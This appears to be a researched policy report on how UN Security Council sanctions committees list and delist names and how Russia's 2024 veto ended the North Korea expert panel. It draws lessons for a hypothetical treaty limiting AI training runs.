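The United States has continued to propose ships to the 1718 Committee for listing, including seven in December 2025. The committee had not dealt with that request when the United States proposed seven more on 27 July 2026, according to 조 (2026) of Voice of America's Korean service. The United States accused the second group of carrying North Korean coal and iron ore between December 2025 and April 2026, and some of them of faking their identity or position signals. It wanted all seven removed from their registers and barred from ports, and it asked for a decision within the standard five working days.

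The evidence had been public for months. On 30 April the Council held an open meeting at which James Byrne, head of the Open Source Centre, a private group that tracks sanctions evasion, showed satellite images and ship-tracking records. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, complained that the ships were sailing to China in particular and urged the committee to act on the earlier names. China's ambassador replied that the United States should examine its own conduct and stop its military exercises. Russia's ambassador blamed American military activity for the tension in the region. According to VOA's *미국, 안보리서 대북제재 위반 선박 제재 추진 예고* (2026), neither ambassador addressed whether the ships had carried the coal.

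The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on either request since July. If the usual limits applied, any hold on the December request would have run out by early October 2026, even with the extension. So either a member has objected or the committee is no longer keeping to its timetable. At least one government has acted alone. In July, South Korea seized the cargo ship Prada, also known as the Sophia, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea seizes cargo vessel suspected of violating UN sanctions* (2026). The December request included the name Sophia.

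### A year without chairs

The committee had no chair at the time of the second ship request, in July 2026. The chair circulates proposals, sets and shortens deadlines, and talks to the members when they disagree. Each year the Council shares out the chairs of all its committees among the elected members. All 15 members have to agree to the whole arrangement, and they are supposed to do so by 1 October of the year before. They did not settle the 2025 chairs until May 2025, when Greece took over the 1718 Committee. As of 17 September 2026, they had still not agreed on the 2026 chairs, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). That was two weeks before the deadline for the 2027 chairs.

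The dispute is about the committee for the sanctions on Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of those sanctions in 2025, and Russia and China maintain that the move was unlawful. Agreeing to appoint a chair would mean conceding that the committee has sanctions to oversee. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, calls the deadlock Russian retaliation for the return of the sanctions, with implicit Chinese support (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Russia's ambassador blamed Western members, who in his view refuse to reconsider sanctions that no longer match conditions on the ground.

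On 19 August the ten elected members and the five countries due to join the Council in 2027 jointly protested the delay, calling it the longest in the Council's history. They did not name the members responsible. According to *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council* (Gungor, 2026), Shamala Kandiah Thompson, who heads Security Council Report, told the Council that it had not gone so long without agreed chairs since the practice began in 1979. She suggested separating the undisputed appointments from the disputed one. The members had kept them all in a single package, so a disagreement about Iran has also left the committees on North Korea and Al-Qaida without chairs.

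The damage varies by committee. The Iran committee has been unable to do any work. In other committees, the Council's president, an office that passes to a different member every month, has filled in for the missing chairs, and the 1267 Committee still listed the two Iraqis in March 2026. A committee can evidently list people without its own chair when no member objects. The lack of a chair matters more for contested names, because a hold can last nine months and each president has only one month to broker a compromise.

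No veto applies to the Council's procedural votes. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to prevent a meeting on Iran, but members voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to hold it, according to the UN. By custom, however, the Council appoints sanctions committee chairs only when every member agrees. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by writing a fixed rotation into its text. The Council's own presidency rotates in alphabetical order without a vote, and it has continued to do so throughout the deadlock.

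## How does a name come off a UN list?

Any UN member state can ask a sanctions committee to remove a name. The committee handles the request much as it handles a new listing, so a single objection keeps the name on the list.

Removal can take years even when nobody has much reason to object. A drone strike reportedly killed the Al-Qaida courier Hassan Ghul in Pakistan on 1 October 2012. The 1267 Committee finished reviewing his entry in November 2021 but removed him only in May 2026, according to the United Nations. Anyone who petitions to remove a dead person from the Yemen list must send the United Nations a death certificate and state whether the heirs are on a sanctions list, presumably so that frozen money does not pass to them.

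The Ombudsperson and the Focal Point for De-listing take petitions directly from listed people, even when no government will ask for their removal or one committee member insists on keeping them listed. The Security Council can also remove anyone by passing a resolution.

### The lawsuit behind the Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson exists largely because of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the 1267 Committee listed in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence, and he sued. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had had no chance to defend himself and no court could review the case against him. He stayed on the UN list, but EU governments now risked having to choose between obeying the Council and obeying their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson through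 resolution 1904. At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and delisting still needed the committee's consensus. The EU's General Court cited these limits when it ruled for Kadi again in September 2010, and in June 2011 resolution 1989 gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations the force they have now. Kadi came off the UN list through the Ombudsperson in October 2012, and the Court of Justice upheld the 2010 ruling in July 2013.

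An AI treaty that required governments to freeze a company's assets could run into the same problem. If the company had never seen the evidence against it, a judge in a member state might stop that state's government from applying the listing, whatever the treaty required.

### From petition to recommendation

Any person, group or company on the 1267 list can petition the Ombudsperson, as can the estate of a listed person who has died. Governments cannot petition for them. By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, 104 of them from individuals acting alone, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025). In 64 cases the petitioner had a lawyer. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was the Ombudsperson at the time.

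The Ombudsperson first spends four months gathering information and can extend this to six. He asks the committee's members, the government that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home country and others what they know. Many are slow to answer. Malanjum (2024) reported in *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that between September 2023 and March 2024 the office sent 37 requests in six cases and received 21 submissions containing information. In the cases still open, 18 governments had yet to reply. Some of the evidence is classified, so the office has made 22 agreements or arrangements for access to it.

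Two months of dialogue follow, which the Ombudsperson can extend to four. He questions the petitioner, in person if possible, to judge the petitioner's credibility and state of mind. In one recent case he could not contact the petitioner directly for security reasons, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer.

The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a confidential report that recommends keeping or ending the listing. He has to judge whether the listing is justified at the time of his review. Someone who once worked for Al-Qaida and has since broken with it can therefore come off the list without proving that the committee was wrong to list him. The same test would suit an AI company that had exceeded a computing limit and then stopped, because the company would not have to deny what it did.

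### Sixty days to agree

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays unless a committee member proposes removal and nobody objects. The committee rejected two petitions after such recommendations, one in October 2024 and one in March 2025, each on the day the Ombudsperson, Malanjum, presented his report.

If the report recommends delisting, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. This rule is called reverse consensus, and the World Trade Organization also uses it when adopting rulings against its members. However, if the committee's members disagree, any of them can have the chair refer the case to the Security Council for a decision within 60 days, and the sanctions stay in force until the Council decides.

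| What members do after a recommendation to delist | What happens to the name |
|---|---|
| All 15 agree to keep the listing | It stays |
| At least one refuses to keep it, and nobody refers the case | It comes off after 60 days |
| An elected member refers the case | The Council votes. Removal needs nine votes and no veto, so the elected member cannot block it alone |
| A permanent member refers the case | The Council votes, and that member can veto the removal |

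The last two rows assume the Council would vote on a resolution to remove the name. If it voted instead on a resolution to keep the name, a veto would help the petitioner. The 60-day rule does not settle which question the Council would vote on.

The rule matters most when the government that proposed a listing disagrees with the Ombudsperson. In two cases open in March 2024, three governments had proposed the listings, and two of them opposed the petitions to be removed. In ordinary committee business, either of the two could have kept the name on the list by objecting, if it was a committee member. Under the Ombudsperson's procedure, their opposition only prevented him from shortening the information-gathering period.

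Members can also let a name come off the list without stating their approval. The Frenchman Lionel Dumont came off on 21 February 2025, exactly 60 days after Malanjum presented the report on him, so it seems the members let the 60-day period run out. His case had taken almost 14 months.

The Council applies the same 60-day rule when the government that proposed a listing asks to end it. If several governments proposed the listing together, all of them must agree to the request. An AI treaty could use this rule in settlements. If the United States proposed listing a Chinese company and later settled with it, no third government could keep the company on the list by objecting, though under the UN version a permanent member could still refer the case to the Council.

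### Has any government used the exception?

Of the 105 petitions that had completed the process by 28 March 2025, 72 succeeded and 33 failed. The successful ones removed 67 people and 28 groups or companies, along with one entity that was already on the list under another name. The committee had removed four more petitioners before the Ombudsperson finished their cases, one petitioner had withdrawn, and two cases were open. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) reproduces the UN notice of another removal through the Ombudsperson on 9 June 2025, which brings the successes to at least 73. In the year to March 2025, two petitions succeeded and three failed, a lower success rate than before, but five cases are too few to show a trend.

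The committee decided all 105 cases, so up to that point no government had taken one to the Council. The United Nations also confirmed, while Malanjum was still in office, that the committee had never overturned a recommendation. In practice, then, one official's recommendation has decided since 2011 whether a petitioner stays on the list.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems that the permanent members would accept any result. A government with damaging intelligence can give it to the Ombudsperson early and change the recommendation. Most petitioners have also mattered little to the great powers, and a referral would turn a confidential disagreement over one of them into a Council vote. A government that expected a delisted AI company to immediately resume a prohibited training run would have a much stronger reason to seek a referral.

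The Ombudsperson has this influence without a secure office. The UN has never made the office a separate body, and Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on budget approval. He had to cancel a trip to interview a petitioner and a character witness because the UN was short of cash, and the committee had to give him two more months. Translations also took longer, which delayed the committee's decisions. He resigned in March 2025, effective 1 October. The office has continued to work, and its latest report covers 16 December 2025 to 14 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *September/August 2026* (2026). The office's mandate lasts until June 2027 (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*), and any permanent member could veto the renewal.

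### The Focal Point, where silence means no

People and companies on the other lists, including the 1718 list, have no Ombudsperson. Since resolution 1730 of 2006 they have been able to petition the Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat. At first the office did little more than forward each petition to the government that had proposed the listing and to the petitioner's home country. If neither commented within three months, the office notified the committee's members. If no member recommended delisting within another month, the committee counted the petition as rejected. A petition could therefore fail without anyone giving an opinion on it, and the petitioner would learn only that the process was over and the name was still listed.

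On 19 July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2744, which replaced this procedure (United Nations, 2024). Switzerland apparently held up a late draft to ask for changes to the delisting steps (Security Council Report, *Sanctions*, 2024). The new procedure copies much of the Ombudsperson's method (United Nations, *Draft resolution*, 2024). The Focal Point gathers information for four months, or six if a government needs more time, and can ask the committee for longer. It then holds a dialogue with the petitioner for two to four months. The Focal Point can question the petitioner and consult the committee's experts, and then writes a report on matters such as whether the petitioner has changed and whether the petition's claims are accurate.

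However, the Focal Point cannot recommend a decision. A petition goes to the committee for a decision only if a committee member, the government that proposed the listing or the petitioner's home country recommends delisting. The committee then applies its normal rule, under which any member can block the removal. If nobody recommends delisting within two months of receiving the report, the petition fails automatically.

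The main improvement for unsuccessful petitioners is that they get an explanation, though it may be incomplete. Within 15 days of hearing that the committee has rejected a petition, the Focal Point must write to the petitioner and describe the process and any facts it can release. The committee can keep its reasons confidential. Under this procedure, a laboratory that had stopped a prohibited training run might get a fair account of its case but stay on the list because no government supported its removal.

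The two-month limit also makes the Focal Point's petitioners depend on the committee's chair to put each report on the agenda. Chairs normally manage both listings and delisting requests, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Council members still have not agreed on the 2026 chairs, so a petition could fail because nobody had scheduled a discussion, unless that month's Council president stepped in.

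Probably no one has been able to use the new procedure yet. The Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint a new Focal Point within three months, by 19 October 2024. In an undated notice to petitioners, the United Nations later said that the new steps would apply only after the appointment, and gave an email address for questions in the meantime. It is unclear whether the Secretary-General has since appointed anyone. The delay matters because resolution 2744 ended the old procedure for petitions filed after the resolution was adopted.

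The North Korea list shows how rarely anyone is removed from a list that has no Ombudsperson. It still contains every person and entity added since 2009. Only ships have come off it, including four that China got removed in 2016. Part of the reason is that many of those listed are North Korean officials and state companies still doing the work that put them there, and they have little reason to ask a UN office for help. But a foreign trader who had stopped dealing with North Korea has had no independent official to confirm it.

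### Removal by a vote of the Council

The Security Council can remove names itself by resolution, without waiting for a committee or an independent report. On 6 November 2025 it adopted resolution 2799, which took Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and interior minister, Anas Khattab, off the 1267 list. The vote was 14 to none, with China abstaining. The committee had listed both men more than ten years earlier for their part in the Al-Nusrah Front, Al-Qaida's former branch in Syria. Al-Sharaa later headed its successor, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

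The United States wrote the resolution. According to Security Council Report, no elected member could block the removal alone because the resolution went to the Council, whereas any of them could have done so in the 1267 Committee.

The permanent members began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025, and the United States sent a draft to the whole Council on 9 October. Early versions would also have exempted money for Syria's reconstruction from the asset freeze and allowed help with clearing explosives under the arms embargo. Some members feared this wording would suggest that Syria itself was under sanctions, and others wanted better safeguards against diversion. The United States dropped the exemptions and asked for a quick vote. The rush may have been related to al-Sharaa's visit to the White House on 10 November.

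China objected to the third draft the day before the vote. It wanted the resolution to address foreign fighters in Syria, some of whom have reportedly joined the new government's army. They include members of the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group on the 1267 list. China also wanted the delisting to last for a fixed period, after which the Council could review it. Russia apparently supported these points but voted for the resolution.

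The United States added some language on foreign fighters but no time limit. After the vote, China's representative complained that the sponsor had pushed the text through "to serve its own interests", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025), Removing Syria’s Transitional President, Interior Minister* (2025).

A time limit on the delisting could have given China much more power than its abstention did. If the sanctions had been due to return unless the Council extended the delisting, any permanent member could have restored them by vetoing the extension. China could also have vetoed resolution 2799 itself, but it would then have been the only member voting to keep sanctions on the president of a country the rest of the Council wanted to work with.

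The Council did not need an independent finding that the two men had broken with Al-Qaida, and the resolution left HTS on the list as an alias of the Al-Nusrah Front. Al-Sharaa came off because he had become a head of state whom other governments wanted to meet. An AI company on a list run by the Council could come off for similar political reasons if the permanent members wanted its products badly enough, whether or not it had stopped the work that got it listed.

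## What did the North Korea panel do, and how did one veto end it?

Sanctions committee members are diplomats in New York who cannot search ships or trace payments themselves. The Panel of Experts did that work for the 1718 Committee from 2009 to 2024.

The Security Council created the panel on 12 June 2009, 18 days after North Korea's second nuclear test. In paragraph 26 of *Resolution 1874* (2009), the Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint up to seven experts, who would work "under the direction of the Committee" for an initial period of one year. Their main tasks were to gather and analyse information on how governments were applying the sanctions, especially on violations, and to recommend improvements.

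### Seven seats for seven governments

The Secretary-General had to consult the committee before he appointed anyone, and in 2009 this let any committee member block the choice. A leaked American cable, the US Mission to the UN's *DPRK* (2009), describes what happened. The UN Secretariat waited until it was sure nobody would object before it sent the proposed names to the committee under the five-day no-objection procedure. The five permanent members, Japan and South Korea had each insisted on a seat, which filled all seven seats. Mexico and Costa Rica, then elected members of the Council, delayed approval for about three weeks because the panel had no regional balance. They gave way after the Western permanent members, Japan and South Korea agreed to support a Latin American candidate for the panel on Sudan.

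The panel later grew to eight members, but those seven countries always kept a seat, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, an International Crisis Group analysis (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024). All the experts were supposed to be independent, but diplomats had long suspected that some were not. In the panel's last years, the Chinese and Russian members routinely challenged their colleagues' evidence. In 2021 the Chinese expert took the unusual step of adding dissenting footnotes to a report.

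Five of the eight experts therefore came from the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, so Russia's later complaint of a Western tilt had some basis. But the same arrangement also put a Russian and a Chinese expert on the panel. When all eight signed a report, as they did in early 2017, Russia and China could not easily dismiss it as American propaganda.

### What counted as evidence

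The panel could not compel anyone to cooperate. The Council only urged governments to share what they knew, and the United Nations encouraged them to let the experts visit and inspect seized cargo. The experts also used satellite images, ship-tracking data and North Korea's own state media. They specialized in fields ranging from missile technology and customs to finance and shipping.

The panel did not have to meet a court's standard of proof. A Council working group set common standards for sanctions investigators in 2006, and the American draft that Russia vetoed in 2024, the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024), still referred to them. UN panels have generally taken these standards to mean that they should rely on genuine documents and first-hand inspection where possible, and otherwise on several independent sources. Readers still had to take some findings on trust.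 The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017), its final report for that year, discussed a device that North Korea had presented as a miniaturised nuclear warhead. It cited an unnamed "Member State" for the view that the device did not look like a thermonuclear weapon.

The panel also pressed governments to report how they were applying the sanctions. After the Council tightened the sanctions in March 2016, the panel sent reminders to 90 states that had never filed a report. Over the following 11 months, 76 states reported, compared with 31 in the same period after an earlier resolution, but 116 still had not.

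Each year the panel wrote a midterm and a final report. It gave each report to the committee for discussion, then sent it to the Council, which published it. The 2017 final report reached the committee on 30 January and came out four weeks later. By Green and colleagues' count, the panel delivered 20 reports, and the last was 615 pages long. Customs agencies used the reports to improve their controls, and companies used them to check business partners.

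The panel's reports often recommended people, companies or ships for listing, but the panel could not list anyone, and only governments could formally propose names.

### From a seized ship to a port ban

On 23 July 2016 a Cambodian-flagged cargo ship called the Jie Shun left the North Korean port of Haeju. Egypt intercepted it south of the Suez Canal on 11 August. It was carrying 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades in wooden crates under about 2,300 tonnes of iron ore. The panel investigated, and its 2017 report called the seizure the largest of ammunition in the history of the sanctions. The panel also saw signs that the networks selling North Korea's arms were starting to overlap with those selling its minerals.

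The committee did not list the ship for another eight months. In August 2017 the Council banned all North Korean coal exports and provided for port bans on ships that the committee named. On 11 September it told the committee to name ships that had carried prohibited goods and to report back within 15 days (UN Security Council, 2017), but the committee was a week late.

The United States had proposed eight ships. On 3 October it withdrew four, including one that flew the flag of its ally South Korea, saying they needed "further study with key parties". The committee approved the other four the same day: the Jie Shun, the Petrel 8, the Hao Fan 6 and the Tong San 2. Every UN member then had to keep them out of its ports, except in an emergency or when a ship was returning to its home port, according to Marine Link's *U.N. Bans Four Ships over N.Korea Coal, U.S. Mulls Four More* (2017). The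 committee could also allow entry for humanitarian reasons. Hugh Griffiths, the panel's coordinator, called the decision swift and said it was only a port ban, with no asset freeze or travel ban, TRT World reported.

The ban came nearly 14 months after the seizure. The panel had published its findings in February, but the Council did not provide for bans of this kind until August, so the delay was not the panel's fault. The case also had other sources. A UN diplomat told Reuters that all four ships had links to the illegal coal trade, while the committee wrote in its notice only that they had transported prohibited items. The panel gave the committee a public, detailed account of one ship's cargo, and a government with its own intelligence turned that account into a proposal.

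If inspectors under an AI treaty had the same powers as the panel, they might prove that a company had trained a model above the limit, but the company would stay off the list until a government was willing to propose it.

### Five drafts in a month

The Council renewed the panel's mandate by unanimous vote every year from 2010 to 2023. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Russia tried to narrow the panel's work in 2023 but still voted for the renewal. By the end of that year, other members expected trouble.

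The United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on North Korea, circulated its first text on 26 February 2024, nine weeks before the mandate ran out. Members negotiated on 1, 7 and 14 March. The United States then put a third draft "under silence", the Council's version of the no-objection procedure. China and Russia objected to it on 18 March and to a fourth draft on 21 March. The United States scheduled a vote on a fifth draft for 22 March but postponed it shortly before the meeting to allow more talks. Those talks produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

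China mainly wanted less reporting. It proposed dropping the midterm report and having the committee report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. It also wanted the committee to endorse each panel report before the Council received it, which would have let any committee member keep a report from the Council by refusing to endorse it.

Russia asked for a sunset clause, which would have made the sanctions themselves expire unless the Council renewed them each year. Any permanent member could then have ended every UN sanction on North Korea with a single veto. The United States and most other members rejected this.

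The final American draft made significant concessions to China. It adopted the 120-day cycle and made the midterm report confidential, though the panel would still have briefed all UN members on it orally. It also stated that the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025. South Korea had wanted the text to confirm that the panel could report on individual missile launches, because some of the experts had questioned whether they were allowed to, but under the final wording the panel would only keep the committee informed of violations. The 2024 renewal would therefore have weakened the panel even if Russia had voted for it.

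The United States, Japan and South Korea hoped that the concessions would lead China to restrain Russia. According to Green and colleagues, Chinese diplomats replied that they lacked the influence to stop a Russian veto, and the demand for yearly renewal of the sanctions seems to have surprised them too.

The Council met on 28 March. Russia forced a vote on whether to adopt the agenda and lost, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Thirteen members then voted for the draft extending the panel's mandate, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The experts made a last visit to Kyiv in April and stopped work on the 30th.

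### Russia's reasons and its critics' explanation

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued that the sanctions were "detached from reality". He said they had not stopped North Korea's weapons programmes or brought about talks, and that they hurt ordinary people. He accused the panel of serving the West by repeating biased information, analysing newspaper headlines and relying on poor-quality photographs. He also complained that North Korea was the only country under open-ended sanctions, with no provision for changing them.

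Russia's argument is partly fair. North Korea has built up its arsenal throughout the years of sanctions, and the panel found in its last report that the country was making more of its own missile equipment. But ending the panel did nothing to make the sanctions more effective or more humane. Some of the panel's reports had recommended relief on humanitarian grounds, so Russia removed a source of evidence for the changes it said it wanted.

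The complaint about open-ended sanctions is weaker. In resolution 1874 the Council committed to reviewing the measures and to strengthening, modifying, suspending or lifting them in light of North Korea's compliance. China's ambassador mentioned in the same debate that the measures were reversible. The sanctions on ISIL and Al-Qaida have no end date either. Russia's real difficulty was that any easing needs a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

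Critics said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun to report on its purchases of North Korean shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, which breached sanctions Russia had voted for. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, similarly said the panel had "witnessed too much".

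The timing supports the critics. The sanctions had been just as open-ended in March 2022 and March 2023, when Russia voted to renew the panel. Since then the arms trade had grown. North Korea had sent Russia more than 10,000 containers of military equipment and munitions, which could amount to over 3 million rounds, according to US and South Korean government figures cited in *Russia's Veto* (2024) by the Washington research institute CSIS. Russia and North Korea denied the trade. The panel's last report, published on 7 March 2024, three weeks before the vote, included photographs and details of the arms dealings. The experts were cautious, admitting that they had trouble establishing the scale of the trade and mentioning a claim that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean weapon.

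After the vote, Nebenzia said that Western states wanted the panel in order to channel "unfounded insinuations against the Russian Federation". He came close to conceding the critics' point, since he was objecting at least partly to what the panel was publishing about Russia.

Green and colleagues point to a similar case from August 2023, when Russia vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on Mali after the experts there had reported on the Russian mercenary company Wagner. They also note that Russia, like China, had become more hostile to UN sanctions generally. Both motives were probably at work in the Korean case, and nobody outside the Russian government can say how much each counted. But Russia's general hostility to sanctions doesn't explain why it let the panel continue in 2023 and ended it in 2024.

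### Permanent sanctions, temporary investigators

The veto removed the investigators and left everything else in place.

| | Until 30 April 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions | Binding on every UN member, with no end date | The same |
| The list | Changes need the consent of all 15 committee members | The same |
| The committee | Oversees the sanctions and rules on exemptions | The same, though the Council has not agreed on a chair for 2026 |
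| Independent investigation | Eight experts, two reports a year | None under a UN mandate |

The committee can still ask governments and researchers for evidence, but it works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop the chair from inviting a speaker or requesting information. Eleven governments have set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), outside the UN.

The committee had stopped adding names to the list in 2018, more than five years before the panel ended, and the evidence the panel published in that time did not change this. When the panel ended, governments, banks and shippers lost a regular account of how North Korea was evading the sanctions, from a source that most of them accepted.

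One veto could end the panel because its mandate expired every spring unless the Council voted to renew it. Russia could therefore end it alone, and after 14 smooth renewals few governments had prepared for a refusal. The sanctions stay in force until the Council votes to end them, and any permanent member can veto a resolution to lift them. Russia's proposed sunset clause mattered so much because it would have made the sanctions expire unless renewed, so that a single veto could end them too.

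The yearly vote also gave Russia and China leverage before anyone cast a veto, as China's concessions in 2024 show. Because any permanent member could block the panel's renewal each March, its investigators had a reason to be careful about what they wrote. Green and colleagues do not accuse the panel of holding back, and its reports on Russia suggest that it did not.

An AI treaty could repeat the mistake if its limits on training were permanent but its inspectorate needed a new mandate every year. The inspectorate would be most at risk of losing that mandate just after it caught a powerful state breaking the limits.

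### Why the 1267 team is still working

The 1267 Committee has its own investigators, the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team, which the Council created in 2004. The team's ten experts study ISIL, Al-Qaida and the groups linked to them, report to the committee twice a year, and help keep its list up to date. They do similar work for the committee on the Taliban. Like the North Korea panel, they cannot add anyone to a sanctions list.

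Their mandate runs for about three years at a time. The Council renewed it unanimously in June 2024, less than three months after the veto that ended the North Korea panel.

The longer term helps, since it gives the permanent members fewer chances to object. But the renewals are probably easier mainly because no permanent member supports the groups on the list. Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow on 22 March 2024, the day the Council had originally planned to vote on the Korean panel. China wants the Uyghur militants of the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement to stay on the list. The team's reports therefore give Russia and China information about their own enemies, and seldom accuse a permanent member of breaking the sanctions. The Korean panel was in a similar position in its early years, when Russia supported new sanctions on North Korea, but it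 lost that protection when Russia began buying North Korean weapons.

The 1267 team has the same legal weakness, because its mandate expires unless the Council renews it, while the sanctions it monitors have no end date. Any permanent member could end the team by vetoing its renewal when the current term runs out in June 2027. An AI inspectorate would start in a worse political position than either body, because it would monitor American and Chinese companies from the first day.

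### After the veto

Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, and in April 2024 it debated the veto that ended the North Korea panel. All UN members can speak, and the country that cast the veto may speak first. The debate puts pressure on that country to defend its vote before a much larger audience, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto.

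Some governments, mostly Western, wanted the General Assembly to go further and create its own monitoring body, as it had done for human rights abuses in Syria. No permanent member could have vetoed that. Japan and South Korea, which had the most to gain, doubted that a solid majority would vote for it, according to Green and colleagues. Many governments saw North Korea as somebody else's problem and did not want to quarrel with Russia and China over it. China opposed the idea because it would encroach on the Security Council's authority. The backers would also have had to settle who would pay for the body and how it would report to the Council. The General Assembly never created it.

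The Security Council returned to the subject on 7 May 2025 and again on 30 April 2026, two years to the day after the mandate expired. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing* (2026), Bahrain, Denmark, France, Latvia, Britain and the United States requested the 2026 meeting together with Japan and South Korea. In *Russia's veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*, the British representative, Archie Young, counted about 80 North Korean ballistic missile launches since the veto. That number is weak evidence about the panel's effect, because North Korea launched missiles at least as often while the experts were at work.

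James Byrne of the Open Source Centre presented evidence at the meeting that gave a better idea of what the Council had lost. His team had found five ships making eight trips to load coal or other banned cargo in North Korea between November 2025 and April 2026. One of them, the Orion, left the Russian island of Sakhalin on 6 April and was taking on coal at the port of Songnim within two weeks. Three commercial satellite companies had images of it there. The Orion and one of the other ships were sailing under the Russian flag, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

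Byrne said that his methods met the panel's standards. Russia's ambassador replied that Byrne's organisation was deeply embedded in the British military and political establishment, and that expecting objectivity from it would be laughable. He could not have made quite the same objection to a report signed by a Russian expert. The ambassador also repeated Moscow's 2024 offer to discuss easing the sanctions.

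France, Latvia, Panama and Greece all called for the panel's return or regretted its absence. Liberia, an elected member with no stake in the Korean dispute, made the most specific proposal. It asked the Council to set up an interim verification body within six months, with technical staff and the authority to combine information from governments, UN agencies and credible private researchers. It also warned that the risk of treating allegations as evidence had grown since the panel ended. But the Council would have to pass a resolution to give such a body a mandate, and Russia could veto that too. In 2026 the experts on the Iran sanctions also faced a veto.

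## Can governments outside the Council replace an expert panel?

Russia's veto ended the Panel of Experts but could not stop other governments from investigating on their own. On 16 October 2024, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), according to Security Council Report. The other eight members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The steering committee first met in Washington on 19 February 2025. The team's stated purpose is to help states carry out the existing UN resolutions on North Korea by publishing reports on violations and successful enforcement (Global Affairs Canada's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team Steering Committee inaugural meeting joint statement* (2025)).

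### Who does the investigating

MSMT's 11 member governments supply the evidence themselves, and the team adds open sources such as press reports. In the introduction to its third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team admits that it cannot independently verify everything in the press reports it cites. It still claims high confidence in its findings because those reports agree with what it already understood. Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, since much of that understanding presumably came from the members' intelligence services.

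The team has explained little about its staff and funding. Neither that introduction nor the letter that presented the first report to the Council gives a budget or names an investigator. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) refers to the members' "delegates", so each government probably assigns and pays its own officials. The UN panel's experts were consultants, and UN guidelines set out their fees and travel allowances.

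### Three reports in two years

The first report, published on 29 May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The members found that in 2024 North Korea had sent Russia artillery, ballistic missiles and combat vehicles, and that Russia had sent air defence systems in return. They also accused Russia of training North Korean troops, supplying far more refined petroleum than the Council's yearly cap allows, and maintaining banned banking ties. More than 11,000 North Korean soldiers had gone to Russia since October 2024.

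All 11 governments signed the letter that sent this report to the Council (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 29 May 2025*, 2025). The UN circulated the letter and the report under a UN document number, so every Council member received them. In the letter, the governments also encouraged the 1718 Committee to consider the findings, though Russia can block any action there.

The second report, dated 22 October 2025, covered cyberattacks, cryptocurrency theft and North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities. In January 2026 the US State Department said North Korea had stolen another $400 million in cryptocurrency since the report came out, bringing the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

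Much of what the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reported about North Korea's IT workers was already known in pieces. According to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), the team's contribution was to work out which state, party and military bodies run the workers, identify the front companies in between, and trace the workers to organisations on the UN list. The UN freeze on a listed organisation extends to its front companies, so a government that accepts the team's evidence about a front company should freeze that company's assets even if the committee never lists it.

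The third report, published on 16 September 2026, covered North Koreans working abroad. In 2017 the Council barred states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and ordered states to send those workers home by 2019. The team estimated that 35,600 to 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries and had earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The government keeps 80 to 90 percent of their wages.

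Most of the uncertainty in the count comes from China, where the estimate is 20,000 to 70,000 workers. The estimate for Russia is 15,000 to 30,000. Subtracting both from the total leaves only about 600 to 1,300 workers in all other host countries combined, so the governments most likely to cooperate with the team can do little to change it.

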